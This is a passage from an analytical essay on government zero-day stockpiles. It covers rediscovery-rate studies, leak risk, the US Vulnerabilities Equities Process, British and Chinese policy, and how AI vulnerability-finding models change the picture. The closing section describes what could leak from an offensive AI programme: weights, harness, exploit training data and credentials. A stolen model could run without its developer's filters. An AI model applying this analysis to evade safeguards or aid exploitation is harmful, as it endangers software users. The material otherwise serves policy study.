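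The other mistake was the suggestion, in the July abstract by Herr and colleagues, that rediscovery of flaws the US government keeps secret might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year. They had applied their rediscovery rates to a Columbia University estimate that the NSA held between 50 and 250 flaws, and assumed that half of the rediscoveries would do no harm. Herr and Schneier conceded that this was at best a thought experiment, because nobody outside the government knows what kinds of flaws the agency keeps.

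The revised rates have weaknesses too. People gain little by reporting a flaw once a patch is public, so later rediscoveries go uncounted, and some projects keep poor records even before then. Two teams found Heartbleed, a very serious flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but the project's records credit only one of them, so the 3.5 per cent rate for OpenSSL is probably too low. Other problems push the rates up. Some people report one flaw under several names to collect more rewards, and researchers often pick up hints from each other about where to look, so their finds are not fully independent.

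### Why the figures differ

The two teams studied different kinds of flaws. BUSBY's researchers wanted flaws they could turn into working exploits for demanding customers, whereas people who report bugs will report anything serious, including flaws that nobody could exploit. Many reporters also use the same automatic testing tools. Figures that Bugcrowd, a company that manages rewards for bug reports, gave Herr and colleagues suggest that the kind of flaw affects how often it is rediscovered. Bugcrowd's researchers rediscovered 16.9 per cent of the most severe flaws but 28.1 per cent of those one grade down.

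The two studies also defined rediscovery differently. Herr and colleagues counted any case where two parties found the same flaw, while Ablon and Bogart counted only cases where an outsider published a flaw that BUSBY already had. The gap between their rediscovery rates is widest over short periods. After three months, others had rediscovered 9.5 per cent of the Chrome flaws and 20.2 per cent of the Android ones, compared with 0.87 per cent of the BUSBY flaws in the RAND study.

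Herr and colleagues objected that RAND's sample was small, with perhaps nine usable flaws per year, and that nobody could check it because the data are secret. Both criticisms are fair, but BUSBY's flaws probably resemble an intelligence agency's stockpile much more closely than the flaws in Chrome's bug reports do.

A more serious problem is that neither study counts flaws that a rival agency finds and keeps secret, which are the rediscoveries a government most needs to know about. Ablon and Bogart used public finders as a stand-in for such rivals and acknowledged that this was a "weak assumption". Motherboard's headline, "Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds", therefore goes further than the evidence. Under RAND's method, the flaws that Buckeye and APT31 exploited with their versions of NSA tools would have counted as secret until Microsoft patched them.

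Some of the gap comes from how RAND calculated its rate. At 5.76 per cent a year, half of a stockpile would take nearly 12 years to become public, but half of BUSBY's flaws were public in about five. If the risk is constant, an average life of 6.9 years implies a rate of about 13.5 per cent a year, close to Herr's 12.7.

RAND's two results conflict for at least two reasons. The survival curve leaves out flaws in abandoned software, flaws that programmers removed by accident and uncertain cases. These 58 exploits had no known independent finder, so omitting them makes discovery look faster than it was. The yearly figure makes discovery look slower because it is a median, which hardly changes if a few years have many discoveries and most have few. With 30-day periods, the median falls to zero because the stockpile lost no flaws in most months, even though it kept losing them over the years.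 The true rate for BUSBY's stockpile probably lies between 5.76 and 13.5 per cent.

### What the rates mean for a stockpile

Let r be the chance that somebody else finds a given flaw in a year. The chance that the flaw stays secret is 1 − r for one year and, if r stays constant, (1 − r)^T for T years.

Suppose an agency holds 100 flaws for five years. If each flaw has a 5.7 per cent chance per year of being found by someone else, about 75 will still be secret at the end (100 × 0.943^5). If the chance is 20 per cent, about 33 will be (100 × 0.8^5).

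| Yearly rate | Basis | Found by others in 5 years, out of 100 | Years until others have found half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | RAND's yearly median | 25 | 11.8 |
| 12.7% | Harvard's revised rate | 49 | 5.1 |
| 13.5% | RAND's average life of 6.9 years | 52 | 4.8 |
| 20% | Top of Harvard's withdrawn range | 67 | 3.1 |
| 21.9% | Android alone | 71 | 2.8 |

An official who relies on the 5.7 per cent rate will expect to lose a quarter of the stockpile in five years, but BUSBY's own survival curve suggests losing half.

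The formula treats every flaw as equally easy to find, but people find the easy ones first, so a flaw that has stayed secret for five years is probably safer than a new one. BUSBY's flaws show this pattern slightly. At a constant risk, a quarter of them would have been exposed within two years. It took a year and a half, but after that a constant risk fits the data well. Using Harvard's figures as yearly rates is harder to justify, because the team could observe each flaw only between the first report and the patch, which may be only weeks.

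The formula also doesn't distinguish between finders. If a friendly researcher finds the flaw and tells the vendor, the agency loses its exploit and everybody else becomes safer. Blowback happens only when a hostile finder discovers the flaw before it is patched. So if those rates are right, the 49 or 52 flaws in the table are an upper limit on how many could cause harm through rediscovery. Neither study can be used to estimate how far below that limit the real number is.

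### Losing everything at once

Rediscovery exposes the flaws in a stockpile one at a time, but a leak like the one the Shadow Brokers published can expose a large part of it in a day. If r is the yearly chance that a given flaw is rediscovered and q is the yearly chance of a leak that exposes the whole stockpile, the probability that a flaw stays secret for T years is (1 − r)^T × (1 − q)^T.

Nobody outside the agencies knows q, the yearly chance of a leak that exposes the whole stockpile. If q were 5 per cent, and r, the yearly chance of losing any one flaw without a leak, were 12.7 per cent, an agency that started with 100 flaws would have about 39 left after five years, on average. It would almost never have exactly that number, because there is a 77 per cent chance of no leak, which would leave about 51 flaws, and a 23 per cent chance of a leak, which would leave none.

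Rediscoveries are independent of one another, like kitchen fires in different houses, so the share of flaws that others find becomes more predictable as the stockpile grows. With 100 flaws and no leak, others will usually have found between 39 and 59 after five years. With 10,000 flaws, the share will almost always be within about one percentage point of 49 per cent. A leak exposes many flaws at once, as a flood damages many houses on the same plain, so a larger stockpile makes the worst case worse. The chance of a leak stays at 23 per cent whether the agency holds 100 flaws or 10,000, but a leak of the larger stockpile exposes a hundred times as many.

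Each leaked flaw is also likely to do more damage than a rediscovered one. Someone who rediscovers a flaw still has to write an exploit, which took BUSBY's researchers a median of 22 days. A thief gets finished exploits, and vendors then have to fix many flaws at once. An agency can limit the loss by keeping its tools on separate systems, which the CIA had mostly failed to do.

RAND's figures probably reflect little of the risk of leaks. The exploit developers whom Ablon and Bogart interviewed did not believe that any of their exploits had been lost to a leak, but they seldom know what their customers do with the exploits.

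The Shadow Brokers' release provides a small check on the rediscovery rate, r. Someone else had already found and used one of five serious flaws in the release, and the vendor had patched it. That is 20 per cent, but Herr and colleagues warn against relying on that figure because nobody knows what share of the NSA's stockpile leaked. It is also not a yearly rate, since the agency may have held the flaws for many years.

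### Are vulnerabilities sparse or dense?

Even when others are likely to rediscover a flaw, the case for disclosing it depends on how many other flaws would work just as well. Patching one flaw in a photo viewer helps a lot if there are only five others, but barely slows an attacker down if there are 1,000.

Security experts have argued for years about how common vulnerabilities are. As Ablon and Bogart summarise the debate, Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the Harvard study, believes they are plentiful, while Dan Geer thinks they are sparse enough for the US government to corner the market by buying them up. Direct measurement is difficult because undiscovered flaws can't be counted. Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter estimated in 2006 that the OpenBSD operating system had at most about one reported vulnerability per 30,000 lines of code, but that excludes unreported ones.

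In a simple model, a program has M flaws, all equally easy to find, and other people find k of them each year. The chance r that they find the agency's flaw in a given year is k/M. If they find 10 of 50, r is 20 per cent, and disclosing one flaw removes 2 per cent of the flaws an attacker could use. If they find 10 of 1,000, r is 1 per cent and disclosure removes 0.1 per cent. The agency can therefore keep its secret for a long time if the program has many flaws, and disclosure would help users very little. When flaws are few, others will soon find the agency's flaw anyway, and disclosing it helps users much more.

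On this model, a low r supports retention in two ways. But the model wrongly assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. If a program had only a few flaws, all very hard to find, r would be low, yet fixing one would remove a large share of the flaws a capable rival could use. Ablon and Bogart accept that the low overlap they found could mean either that there are many flaws or that there are a few that are hard to find.

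There is some evidence that difficulty matters more than density. HackerOne, a company that runs rewards programmes for bug reports, worked with researchers at Harvard and MIT on a simulation that produced a rediscovery rate of 9 per cent for immature software and less than 1 per cent for well-tested software. Well-tested software should have fewer flaws left, so density alone would predict the opposite. (The team had not published its method when Herr and colleagues reviewed the work, so this is weak evidence.)

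Disclosing one flaw can also lead to fixes for others. Exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that when somebody publishes a flaw, other people rush to examine the same code and find more. This benefits users, at least once the vendor has fixed the additional flaws, and the simple model leaves that benefit out. The disadvantage for an agency is that disclosing one flaw may lead other people to the ones it wanted to keep.

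Vulnerabilities are probably sparse in some programs and dense in others. They look sparse in curl, the networking code in which Claude Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability. The same model found thousands of zero-days elsewhere, which suggests that vulnerabilities are dense in a lot of other software. Running increasingly capable models on the same code may be the most practical way to find out, since they should eventually find very little in a program where vulnerabilities are sparse.

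### What AI does to the rate

The Harvard and RAND data end by 2017, so every rate in the table above comes from a time when people searched for flaws with fairly simple tools. The number of known flaws has risen sharply since then. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports 5,045 disclosures in January and 10,740 in August. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing how fast people find and exploit vulnerabilities, and which types they find.

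These totals suggest that r is rising, but measuring it would require knowing how many of the newly disclosed flaws were already in somebody's stockpile. In the simple model, r doubles if others find twice as many flaws in the same software. If r rose from 12.7 to 25.4 per cent, others would find 77 of the agency's 100 flaws in five years rather than 49. The real effect will be smaller if many of the new reports concern new code or flaws that no agency would want.

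There is reason to think it won't be much smaller. According to Kovacs (2026), in *Google*, the same research found that flaws AI discovers are more likely to allow remote code execution, which lets an attacker run commands on someone else's computer from a distance. Agencies especially value these flaws, so AI-assisted searches may be finding the most valuable ones in their stockpiles.

AI could also make different teams more likely to find the same flaws. Herr and colleagues noted that when a testing tool is widely available, several parties can find the same flaw with it, and Ablon and Bogart noted that even deeply buried flaws can have a high overlap if everyone searches the same way. Thousands of people now run the same few models on the same code. The curl result fits this, since the earlier scanners had left Mythos Preview almost nothing to find, but a single project is weak evidence.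 Measuring how much the models' findings overlap would require a study of duplicate reports like Harvard's, with a record of which model each finder used.

The effect may differ between open-source and closed-source software. *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* predicts that attackers with AI will concentrate on open-source software, because flaws are easier to find when the source code is available. The open-source and closed-source flaws in BUSBY had almost identical lifespans. If AI mainly speeds up the reading of source code, secret flaws in closed-source programs will start to outlast those in open-source ones.

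### Will governments run out of exploits?

Matthew Green, a professor of cryptography, has argued that AI could shrink the supply of exploits that governments depend on. As *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) explains, police and intelligence agencies get around encryption by buying hacking tools that rely on security flaws. If technology companies use AI to search their own products continuously and patch what they find, fewer flaws will be left for anyone else.

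Experts disagree about this, according to ThreatCluster's *AI Threatens Government Hacking Capabilities Amid Vulnerability Decline* (2026). Some think that governments short of exploits would go back to demanding that software makers build backdoors into their products. The researcher Luna Tong sees a "gold rush" in finding bugs now and expects bugs to be scarce later.

Green's argument is strongest where vulnerabilities are sparse and vendors patch quickly. It doesn't apply to abandoned software, where no patch will come however many flaws AI finds, and it works slowly where users don't install updates. Attackers exploited 141 vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, as Greig reports. Google attributed the rise mainly to attackers turning risky flaws into working exploits faster, and not to a flood of new zero-days. (Its later count of exploited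 zero-days for August, nearly three times the monthly average for 2025, makes the second half of that explanation look less secure.)

The strongest counterargument is that agencies can use AI too. Suppose an agency adds n flaws to its stockpile each year, and others find a share r of the stockpile each year. The stockpile grows until losses equal additions, at n/r flaws. An agency that adds 20 flaws a year and loses 10 per cent ends up with 200. If AI lets it add 100 a year, but r rises to 50 per cent, it still ends up with 200.

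Those flaws would not stay secret as long, but an agency may not need them to. One team of exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that customers were happy if an exploit stayed secret for at least 12 months. If AI can also write an exploit in hours rather than the 22 days BUSBY took, even a flaw that stays secret for a few months can be useful.

However, an agency that uses the same models as everyone else will tend to find the same flaws, which vendors will soon patch. To keep a flaw secret for years, the agency needs to find one that widely available models miss, using a better model, unusual expertise or access to code that others cannot see. Green is probably right that such flaws will become harder to find as public models improve.

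A stockpile that empties and refills quickly is worse for everyone else than a stable one of the same size. In the example, others used to find 20 of the agency's secret flaws each year and now find 100. Some finders will report the flaws to the vendor, but if the share of hostile finders stays the same, five times as many flaws that the agency could have disclosed will reach people who want to exploit them.

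## How governments decide whether to keep or disclose a vulnerability

An American agency that finds a zero-day is supposed to submit it to the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), in which intelligence, law enforcement, military and civilian agencies debate whether to keep or disclose it, and vote if they can't agree. "Equities" here means the interests each agency has at stake. The current rules are in the *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), usually called the charter.

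### How the process began

In January 2008 President George W. Bush signed a directive that told several departments to plan how offensive capabilities could help defend American networks. The planners saw that one part of the government might want to keep a flaw that another part wanted fixed, according to Schwartz and Knake (2016), in *Government’s Role in Vulnerability Disclosure*, and a working group wrote a procedure for settling such conflicts. (Schwartz and Knake had both directed cybersecurity policy at the White House.)

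The U.S. government's procedure for deciding whether to keep or disclose a vulnerability took effect on 16 February 2010. It became public five years later, heavily redacted, after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for it. Under *Commercial and Government Information Technology and Industrial Control Product or System Vulnerabilities* (2015), the NSA ran the secretariat, and a board drawn from several agencies made the decisions. If the board could not agree, it decided by majority vote, and the losing side could appeal. Agencies did not have to submit vulnerabilities they had found before the start date.

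For the first few years, agencies mostly didn't follow the review process. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* quotes Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, as saying that the NSA reviewed the vulnerabilities it found, but that the cases did not reach the White House. If the NSA did start using EternalBlue around 2012, the departments that protect hospitals and businesses probably had no say in the original decision to keep it.

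In April 2014 Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known about Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, for at least two years and had exploited it. The agency denied this. Daniel (2014) then published nine questions he wanted answered whenever an agency proposed to keep a flaw secret. They included how much the country relied on the software, how badly the government needed the intelligence, and whether it could use the flaw briefly and then disclose it. He promised a bias towards disclosure but set no fixed rules. Four months earlier, a presidential review group had recommended a stricter policy that would let agencies use a zero-day only rarely, briefly and for high-priority intelligence.

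The charter followed on 15 November 2017, six months after WannaCry. It put the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy, in charge of the process. It also gave priority to the public's interest in cybersecurity unless there was a "demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw.

### One flaw's path through the process

Suppose an NSA researcher finds the flaw in the photo viewer, which both American hospitals and a foreign ministry use. Because the flaw is newly discovered and not publicly known, the NSA must submit it. (A badly configured server would not qualify.)

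| Step | Time allowed | The photo viewer |
|---|---|---|
| The finder submits the flaw with a recommendation | As soon as practicable | The NSA wants to keep it, to spy on the ministry |
| The secretariat tells the other agencies | One business day | They all receive a description |
| Agencies declare an interest and agree or object | Five business days | Homeland Security objects because of the hospitals |
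| Experts from the two sides try to agree | Seven business days | They fail |
| The board decides, by majority vote if necessary | It normally meets monthly | It votes to keep the flaw |
| An agency that lost can take the dispute to the National Security Council | – | Homeland Security lets the decision stand |
| The board reviews the decision | Every year | The flaw comes back the following spring |

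The deadlines before the vote add up to 13 business days, and the wait for a meeting may add a month. Suppose that in September the NSA notices criminals using the flaw. It must tell the secretariat, and the members have one business day to decide whether to disclose. If they vote to disclose, the NSA has seven business days to inform the vendor, but nobody can set a deadline for the vendor's patch.

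The board can also choose something between disclosure and secrecy. It can tell only selected organisations, restrict how an agency uses the flaw, or let the vendor know by "indirect means", which the charter does not explain. In the example, it could have let the NSA use the flaw only against the ministry.

Ten bodies have seats: the Departments of State, the Treasury, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce, the CIA, the White House budget office, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the spy agencies. The NSA takes part through Defense and the FBI through Justice. The members that mainly protect networks or deal with business outnumber the ones that hack, but the NSA runs the secretariat and will usually know more than the other members about a flaw its own researchers found.

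The members weigh four sets of considerations. The first is defensive and covers how many people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether users would install a patch. They weigh these against the second, the flaw's value for intelligence, policing and military operations, including whether the agency has another way in. The third and fourth are what would happen to the government's relations with industry and with other countries if its knowledge of the flaw came out.

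The charter assigns no weights to these considerations. Katie Moussouris, a former security strategist at Microsoft, told Zero Day that no reliable formula exists and that even vendors struggle to measure the risk. A company may know how many customers bought its photo viewer but not how many manufacturers built the same code into medical scanners or cash machines. The NHS's scanners, which had Windows XP built in, were an example.

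### What the published counts leave out

For years officials said that the government disclosed more than 90 per cent of the flaws it reviewed, without giving the number. The first count is in ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, a single page that Senator Ron Wyden published in early 2025. In fiscal 2023 (October 2022 to September 2023), the government disclosed 39 vulnerabilities. Of these, 29 were new, and the board had kept the other ten secret in an earlier year. Figures for later years do not seem to be public.

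Nobody can check the 90 per cent claim without knowing how many flaws the board kept. The board kept about three if the 29 new disclosures were 90 per cent of that year's new cases, and 29 if they were half.

Even a confirmed disclosure rate of 90 per cent would be a poor measure of the danger, because an agency could disclose nine minor flaws and keep one as powerful as EternalBlue. It could also use a flaw for years before disclosing it, as may have happened with the ten older ones. ODNI did not say how long the government had held those ten or why the board changed its mind. If it did so because someone else had begun exploiting them, the figures would contain direct evidence of how often others find flaws the government holds. Outside researchers have had to estimate this from bug reports and a private stockpile.

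The number of those 39 flaws that vendors later patched is "unknown", because the intelligence agencies don't collect that information. Congress requires an unclassified count of disclosed flaws known to have been patched, under *Title 50* of the U.S. Code, and ODNI has had to publish it since 2022. It is strange that the agencies don't record this, since the purpose of disclosure is to get flaws patched.

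Schwartz and Knake note that the British spy agency GCHQ announced it had disclosed 20 previously unknown flaws in the first quarter of 2016. That is about twice the American pace, but it covers a single quarter seven years before the American figure, and GCHQ may have counted differently.

### Flaws that bypass the board

An agency that buys a vulnerability under a non-disclosure agreement does not have to submit it for review. Zero Day explains that sellers ask for such agreements when they want to sell the same flaw to other customers. The exemption therefore covers the purchased flaws that other people are most likely to have.

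In 2016, the FBI paid an outside party to unlock the iPhone of a gunman who had carried out an attack in San Bernardino, California. It then said it could not submit the method for review because it had not bought the rights to the technical details. Without those details, an agency can't tell the vendor what to fix, even though it can use the flaw.

Flaws that foreign governments share under an agreement are also exempt, because an ally would soon stop sharing its secrets if they went to ten American agencies and then to Microsoft. But American hospitals are as exposed to a flaw that an ally found as to one that an American agency found. Each agency must report its exempt flaws to the board's chair and tell the other members how many it has. The congressional intelligence committees receive the totals in a classified report, but the public does not see them.

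The other gap is that Congress has put only the reporting part of the process into law. The U.S. Code requires intelligence agencies to tell the committees within 30 days if they significantly change how they decide which flaws to submit, but it does not require them to submit or disclose any. A president could rewrite the charter, or neglect the process as happened after 2010. Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, told Zero Day that he could easily imagine the Trump administration switching the default from disclosing flaws to keeping them.

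### Britain and China

GCHQ published its own equities process in November 2018, which also starts from a presumption in favour of disclosure. A panel of technical experts from the intelligence agencies first considers each flaw, and disputed cases go to a board whose chair usually comes from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), GCHQ's defensive arm. The head of the NCSC handles cases escalated beyond the board, and exceptional ones can reach the foreign secretary. GCHQ reviews each decision to keep a flaw at least once a year.

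The British process leaves more to one agency, GCHQ, than the American process does, though GCHQ's defensive side chairs it. Britain also gives an outsider a larger role, because a senior judge, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, oversees the process. The exemptions overlap with the American ones. GCHQ does not normally review a flaw if the ally that shared it has already considered the same questions, or if the vendor no longer supports the software. The second exemption is reasonable when the vendor will never issue a patch, but vendors sometimes patch unsupported software, as Microsoft did with its emergency update for Windows XP after WannaCry.

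China collects vulnerabilities that others have found, whereas the American and British processes decide what happens to those the state has found. Since September 2021, companies that sell software or network equipment in China have had to report any vulnerability in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about it. Researchers may not give details of an unpublished flaw to anyone abroad except the vendor. An engineer at Alibaba's cloud business reported the very serious Log4Shell flaw to the American foundation that maintains the affected software. In December 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with the business because it had not promptly told the ministry about the flaw.

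Since the vendor already knows about these flaws and is presumably fixing them, they are no longer zero-days. But patches often take weeks or months, and during that time the state has a list of holes that users cannot close. (The European Union's reporting duty is narrower, covering flaws that attackers are already exploiting, and the American clearinghouse Gold Eagle is a joint effort with industry to find and fix flaws, according to FDD's *The AI Cyber Fix Washington Can’t Afford To Botch* (2026).)

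In a 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found that the ministry shares the reports with other bodies, including the Ministry of State Security, which runs many of China's hacking operations. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese groups were using more zero-days and thought the new rule was a likely cause. This is weaker evidence that the reports reach hackers, because Chinese hacking was growing anyway and a single year's rise could have several explanations.

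The Chinese state used researchers' finds even before the rule existed. In November 2018 a Chinese researcher won a hacking contest in Chengdu with an iPhone exploit. According to a 2021 investigation by *MIT Technology Review*, hackers used it against Uyghurs, a Muslim minority, before Apple issued a patch two months later. Nobody has publicly traced a flaw from a company's compulsory report to an attack. The reports very probably contribute to offensive work, but nobody outside China can say how much.

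### The case for disclosure

Two days after WannaCry, Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* (2017) called on governments to report vulnerabilities to vendors "rather than stockpile, sell, or exploit them". Microsoft wanted this to be an international obligation under the "Digital Geneva Convention" it had proposed three months earlier. It pointed out that vulnerabilities stored by the CIA and the NSA had both become public within a few months, and that civilians had been harmed as a result.

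Microsoft's argument for disclosure applies even if the NSA was right that nobody else would find the flaw behind EternalBlue, because hospitals would still have suffered once somebody stole the exploit. Microsoft has a commercial interest in getting free bug reports from well-funded government hackers, but it also conceded that vendors have the first responsibility for security and that many customers had been slow to patch.

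Schwartz and Knake stop well short of Microsoft's position. They think that giving up zero-days completely would amount to ending signals intelligence, and they accept that police may need to keep a flaw while it is their only source on a suspect. In their view the default should be disclosure, and an agency that keeps a flaw should have to give it up once it has what it wanted. They made a list of changes to bring this about, and the government has adopted some of them:

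| What Schwartz and Knake proposed in 2016 | What happened |
|---|---|
| An executive order that binds every agency | The 2017 charter is only a policy |
| Public criteria | Adopted in 2017 |
| Regular reviews of kept flaws | Adopted in 2017, once a year |
| A ban on buying flaws under non-disclosure terms | Not adopted; these flaws skip the board |
| Moving the secretariat to Homeland Security | Not adopted; the NSA still runs it |
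| Yearly figures for flaws found, kept and disclosed, and for how long agencies kept them | One year's disclosures |

They also wanted Congress to fund more research into vulnerabilities. When the board lets an agency keep a flaw, the agency should immediately start looking for a replacement so that it can disclose the first flaw sooner. An agency that is short of money has a strong reason to keep the flaws it already has.

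### The case for retention

In *Everything You Know About the Vulnerability Equities Process Is Wrong* (2016), Dave Aitel, formerly of the NSA, and Matt Tait, formerly of GCHQ, criticize the process from the intelligence agencies' side. They argue that the board treats each flaw as a separate item to keep or disclose, although intelligence services need it as part of operations that take years to build. They estimate that making full use of a newly found flaw takes about two years. If agencies had to disclose each flaw after a few months, they would lose most of them before getting their full use.

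Disclosing a flaw after using it can also expose past operations. Suppose the NSA has used a flaw in the photo viewer to get into the foreign ministry, which carefully records its network traffic. When the vendor issues a patch, the ministry's analysts can work out what the flaw was, search the old recordings for pictures that exploited it, and find the computers where the NSA left its implants. The NSA may not learn which of its operations have been discovered until much later.

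Aitel and Tait doubt that disclosure does much to protect Americans. Telling Microsoft about a flaw protects Americans from China only if Chinese hackers have the same flaw, and Aitel and Tait saw no clear evidence that they do. They noted that GCHQ had reported two flaws in the Firefox browser, which still lacked a basic protective sandbox. Most intruders don't use zero-days anyway. Russia, China, Iran and North Korea have no comparable limits, so each disclosure deprives the United States of a weapon without reducing its rivals' stocks.

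Aitel and Tait also think hacking replaces worse methods. An agency that can read a target's phone does not need to send someone to plant a microphone, and it has less reason to collect messages in bulk. This is a good argument for having some exploits, but it is much less clear how many an agency needs, or whether it should keep one for software that millions of its own citizens use. Aitel and Tait would disclose a flaw that the government has no use for, or one in software that is common in America and rare among its adversaries.

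### How the two sides answer each other

Just Security's *The Vulnerability Equities Process Should Consider More than Intelligence Community Needs*, a reply to the essay, objected that the process exists to bring in interests other than those of intelligence agencies. American law already limits what agencies may collect about Americans, even when they lose intelligence as a result, and an unpatched flaw can also hurt Americans. The article cited a Windows flaw used by Stuxnet as proof that others do find flaws the government knows about.

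The Just Security article named the wrong Stuxnet flaw. Aitel pointed out in *The Tech Does Not Support the VEP* (2016) that Stuxnet's makers had added that flaw to the worm after Microsoft patched it, so nobody had been keeping it secret. He took the mistake as evidence that policy experts argue about technology they don't understand. Just Security corrected the article and substituted another of the worm's flaws, which researchers had seen in use in June 2010. But the program they had seen using it was Stuxnet itself. Symantec later noticed that a criminal program called Zlob had used the same flaw in November 2008, more than a year before Stuxnet's makers added it, so the substitute is still a valid example.

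Aitel and Tait had asked whether rivals find the same flaws on their own. The best answer came later, when the Chinese groups Buckeye and APT31 turned out to have versions of NSA exploits, because a rival that can copy an exploit doesn't need to find the flaw itself.

The essay's warning about recorded traffic also supports disclosure, because a target that records everything may be able to rebuild the exploit. Buckeye was already using its version almost five months before the essay appeared. Disclosing the vulnerability then puts the agency's old operations at risk, but keeping it secret leaves other users exposed to the copied exploit. The agency can reduce the risk to its operations by removing its implants before it tells the vendor, though it cannot delete the target's recordings.

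The claim that disclosure disarms only one side is partly right, because a patch ends American access to a foreign ministry's computers and does nothing about the ministry's own exploits. But the patch also fixes the flaw in American computers, and Daniel argued that the United States needs secure systems at least as much as anyone else. Which effect is larger depends on who uses the product. Disclosing a flaw in the photo viewer does a lot to protect the American hospitals that use it. If the flaw is in a router sold almost entirely in Iran, disclosure protects almost nobody in the United States, and the case for keeping the flaw secret is strong unless the exploit could spread elsewhere.

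China's reporting rule slightly strengthens the argument for keeping flaws secret. If the NSA reports a flaw to a company that sells in China, the company may have to tell the Chinese ministry before a patch exists. (Aitel and Tait had a similar worry in 2016, that spies would break into the teams in India that prepared Microsoft's patches.) Vendors therefore need to patch quickly, but the risk doesn't justify keeping a flaw secret for years, because once users install the patch, a leak from the vendor no longer endangers them.

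An agency might still be able to gather intelligence without a large stockpile. In January 2016 Rob Joyce, who then ran the NSA's hacking group, told a security conference that spies had easier and less risky ways in than zero-days, such as stolen passwords and flaws that the target had failed to patch. His claim is hard to reconcile with Schwartz and Knake's remark about the end of signals intelligence. It also weakens Aitel and Tait's argument that zero-days matter little to American defence, because if foreign spies can mostly do without them, the NSA can probably do without some of its own. Joyce still wanted to keep some. When he released the charter as a White House official in 2017, he argued that exploits help the government identify attackers and gather evidence against them, and said he knew of no country that disclosed every vulnerability it found.

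The two sides come closest to agreeing on how to make disclosure more useful. Aitel and Tait suggested giving vendors hundreds of flaws at a time, which might push them to rewrite bad code instead of fixing one flaw at a time. Just Security doubted that the NSA had enough flaws for this. The 39 disclosures in fiscal 2023 support that doubt, since collecting 200 at that pace would have taken about five years. Holding flaws back until there were enough would also leave users exposed for longer. In a debate covered in The CyberWire's *The Vulnerabilities Equity Program*, Aitel argued that giving away even a poor flaw can be a serious loss, because it may lie beside an excellent one.

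Aitel and Tait raise a different objection to Schwartz and Knake's plan to find replacements and disclose sooner. They say that very few people can build exploits reliable enough for real operations, and that money alone cannot produce more such people. This shortage was a serious problem in 2016 but is less serious now that AI models write exploits. An agency still has to test the exploits, fit them to its other tools and train people to use them.

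Aitel and Tait also complained that assessing hundreds of flaws a year properly would take an expert staff of thousands. For the few dozen a year that the government is known to disclose, a monthly meeting and a show of hands may be enough. Daniel, who revived the process in 2014, no longer thinks it can handle the number of flaws that AI will find. He and Jason Healey call for changes to it in *After the Flood* (Daniel, 2026).

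## What can leak when the capability is an AI system

The American and British boards consider one flaw at a time, and the danger from a flaw ends once the vendor has released a patch and users have installed it. There is no equivalent remedy if a rival copies an AI model that finds flaws and writes exploits. The original owner can't tell vendors what to patch, because the rival hasn't yet found the flaws it will use.

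### What an offensive AI programme holds

Suppose a government contractor has a model that breaks into computers on request. The contractor's most valuable possession is the model's weights, because a thief with suitable computers could run the model without the developer's filters.

The contractor also has the software that turns the model into an agent, called a *harness*. It gives the model its tools, saves its notes and splits a job among several copies. Iozzo's *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap* found that open-weight models trailed Anthropic's Opus on the harder tasks, but that a good harness closed most of the gap. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, points out that with such software even small models from late 2024 completed some simulated network attacks. A leaked harness can therefore make somebody else's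 weaker model more dangerous. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), from the defence contractor Booz Allen, concluded that testing models on their own materially understates the risk.

To train the model further, the contractor needs examples of vulnerable programs, working exploits and successful attacks. Governments can generate some of this material on practice networks. Experts cited by IAPS warned that the Chinese networks used to rehearse attacks on critical infrastructure could supply training data on which routes succeed.

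Finally, staff and customers need passwords, keys and web addresses to use the model. (The contractor may also have a list of unpatched flaws that the model has found, which would attract thieves in its own right.)

| What leaks | How it could get out | Who could use it | Can the owner undo the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | An intruder or employee copies the file | A state, company or gang with enough AI chips | No |
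| Harness | It leaks along with other source code | Anyone with a capable model | No, though defenders can learn to recognise its traces |
| Exploit training data | An intruder or employee copies it | Hackers at once, AI developers after more training | Partly, by getting the flaws patched |
| Access credentials | Someone shares, steals or guesses them | Anyone, until the owner cancels them | Yes, except for whatever the intruders have already found |

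### A leaked exploit and a leaked model

EternalBlue stopped working on machines that had Microsoft's patch, but someone with a stolen model could respond to a patch by using the model to look for another flaw. IAPS similarly contrasts a fixed stockpile with a system that finds flaws on demand in whatever software a target uses. A thief with a capable model would also have less need for the paid support that Peter Williams promised his Russian buyer.

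Suppose one thief steals 60 working exploits and another steals a model that finds and exploits 12 new flaws a month. In both cases, other people find and patch a fifth of the flaws that thief can exploit every month.

| Months after the theft | Left of the 60 stolen exploits | Exploits available from the stolen model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 0 |
| 3 | 31 | 29 |
| 6 | 16 | 44 |
| 12 | 4 | 56 |

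After t months the first thief has 60 × 0.8^t exploits and the second has 60 × (1 − 0.8^t). The second thief's supply, like an agency's stockpile, levels off when losses equal additions, here at 60. If the first thief published the exploits, as the Shadow Brokers did, vendors would patch them much faster and the difference would be larger.

The owner of a stolen model has one way to fight back. It can use its own copy, which will probably find many of the same flaws, to search the most important software and report what it finds. Anthropic is doing something like this with Project Glasswing, before attackers get similar models. But the owner would have to know about the theft, and the resulting patches would do little for a hospital that takes two months to install them.

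### Running a stolen model

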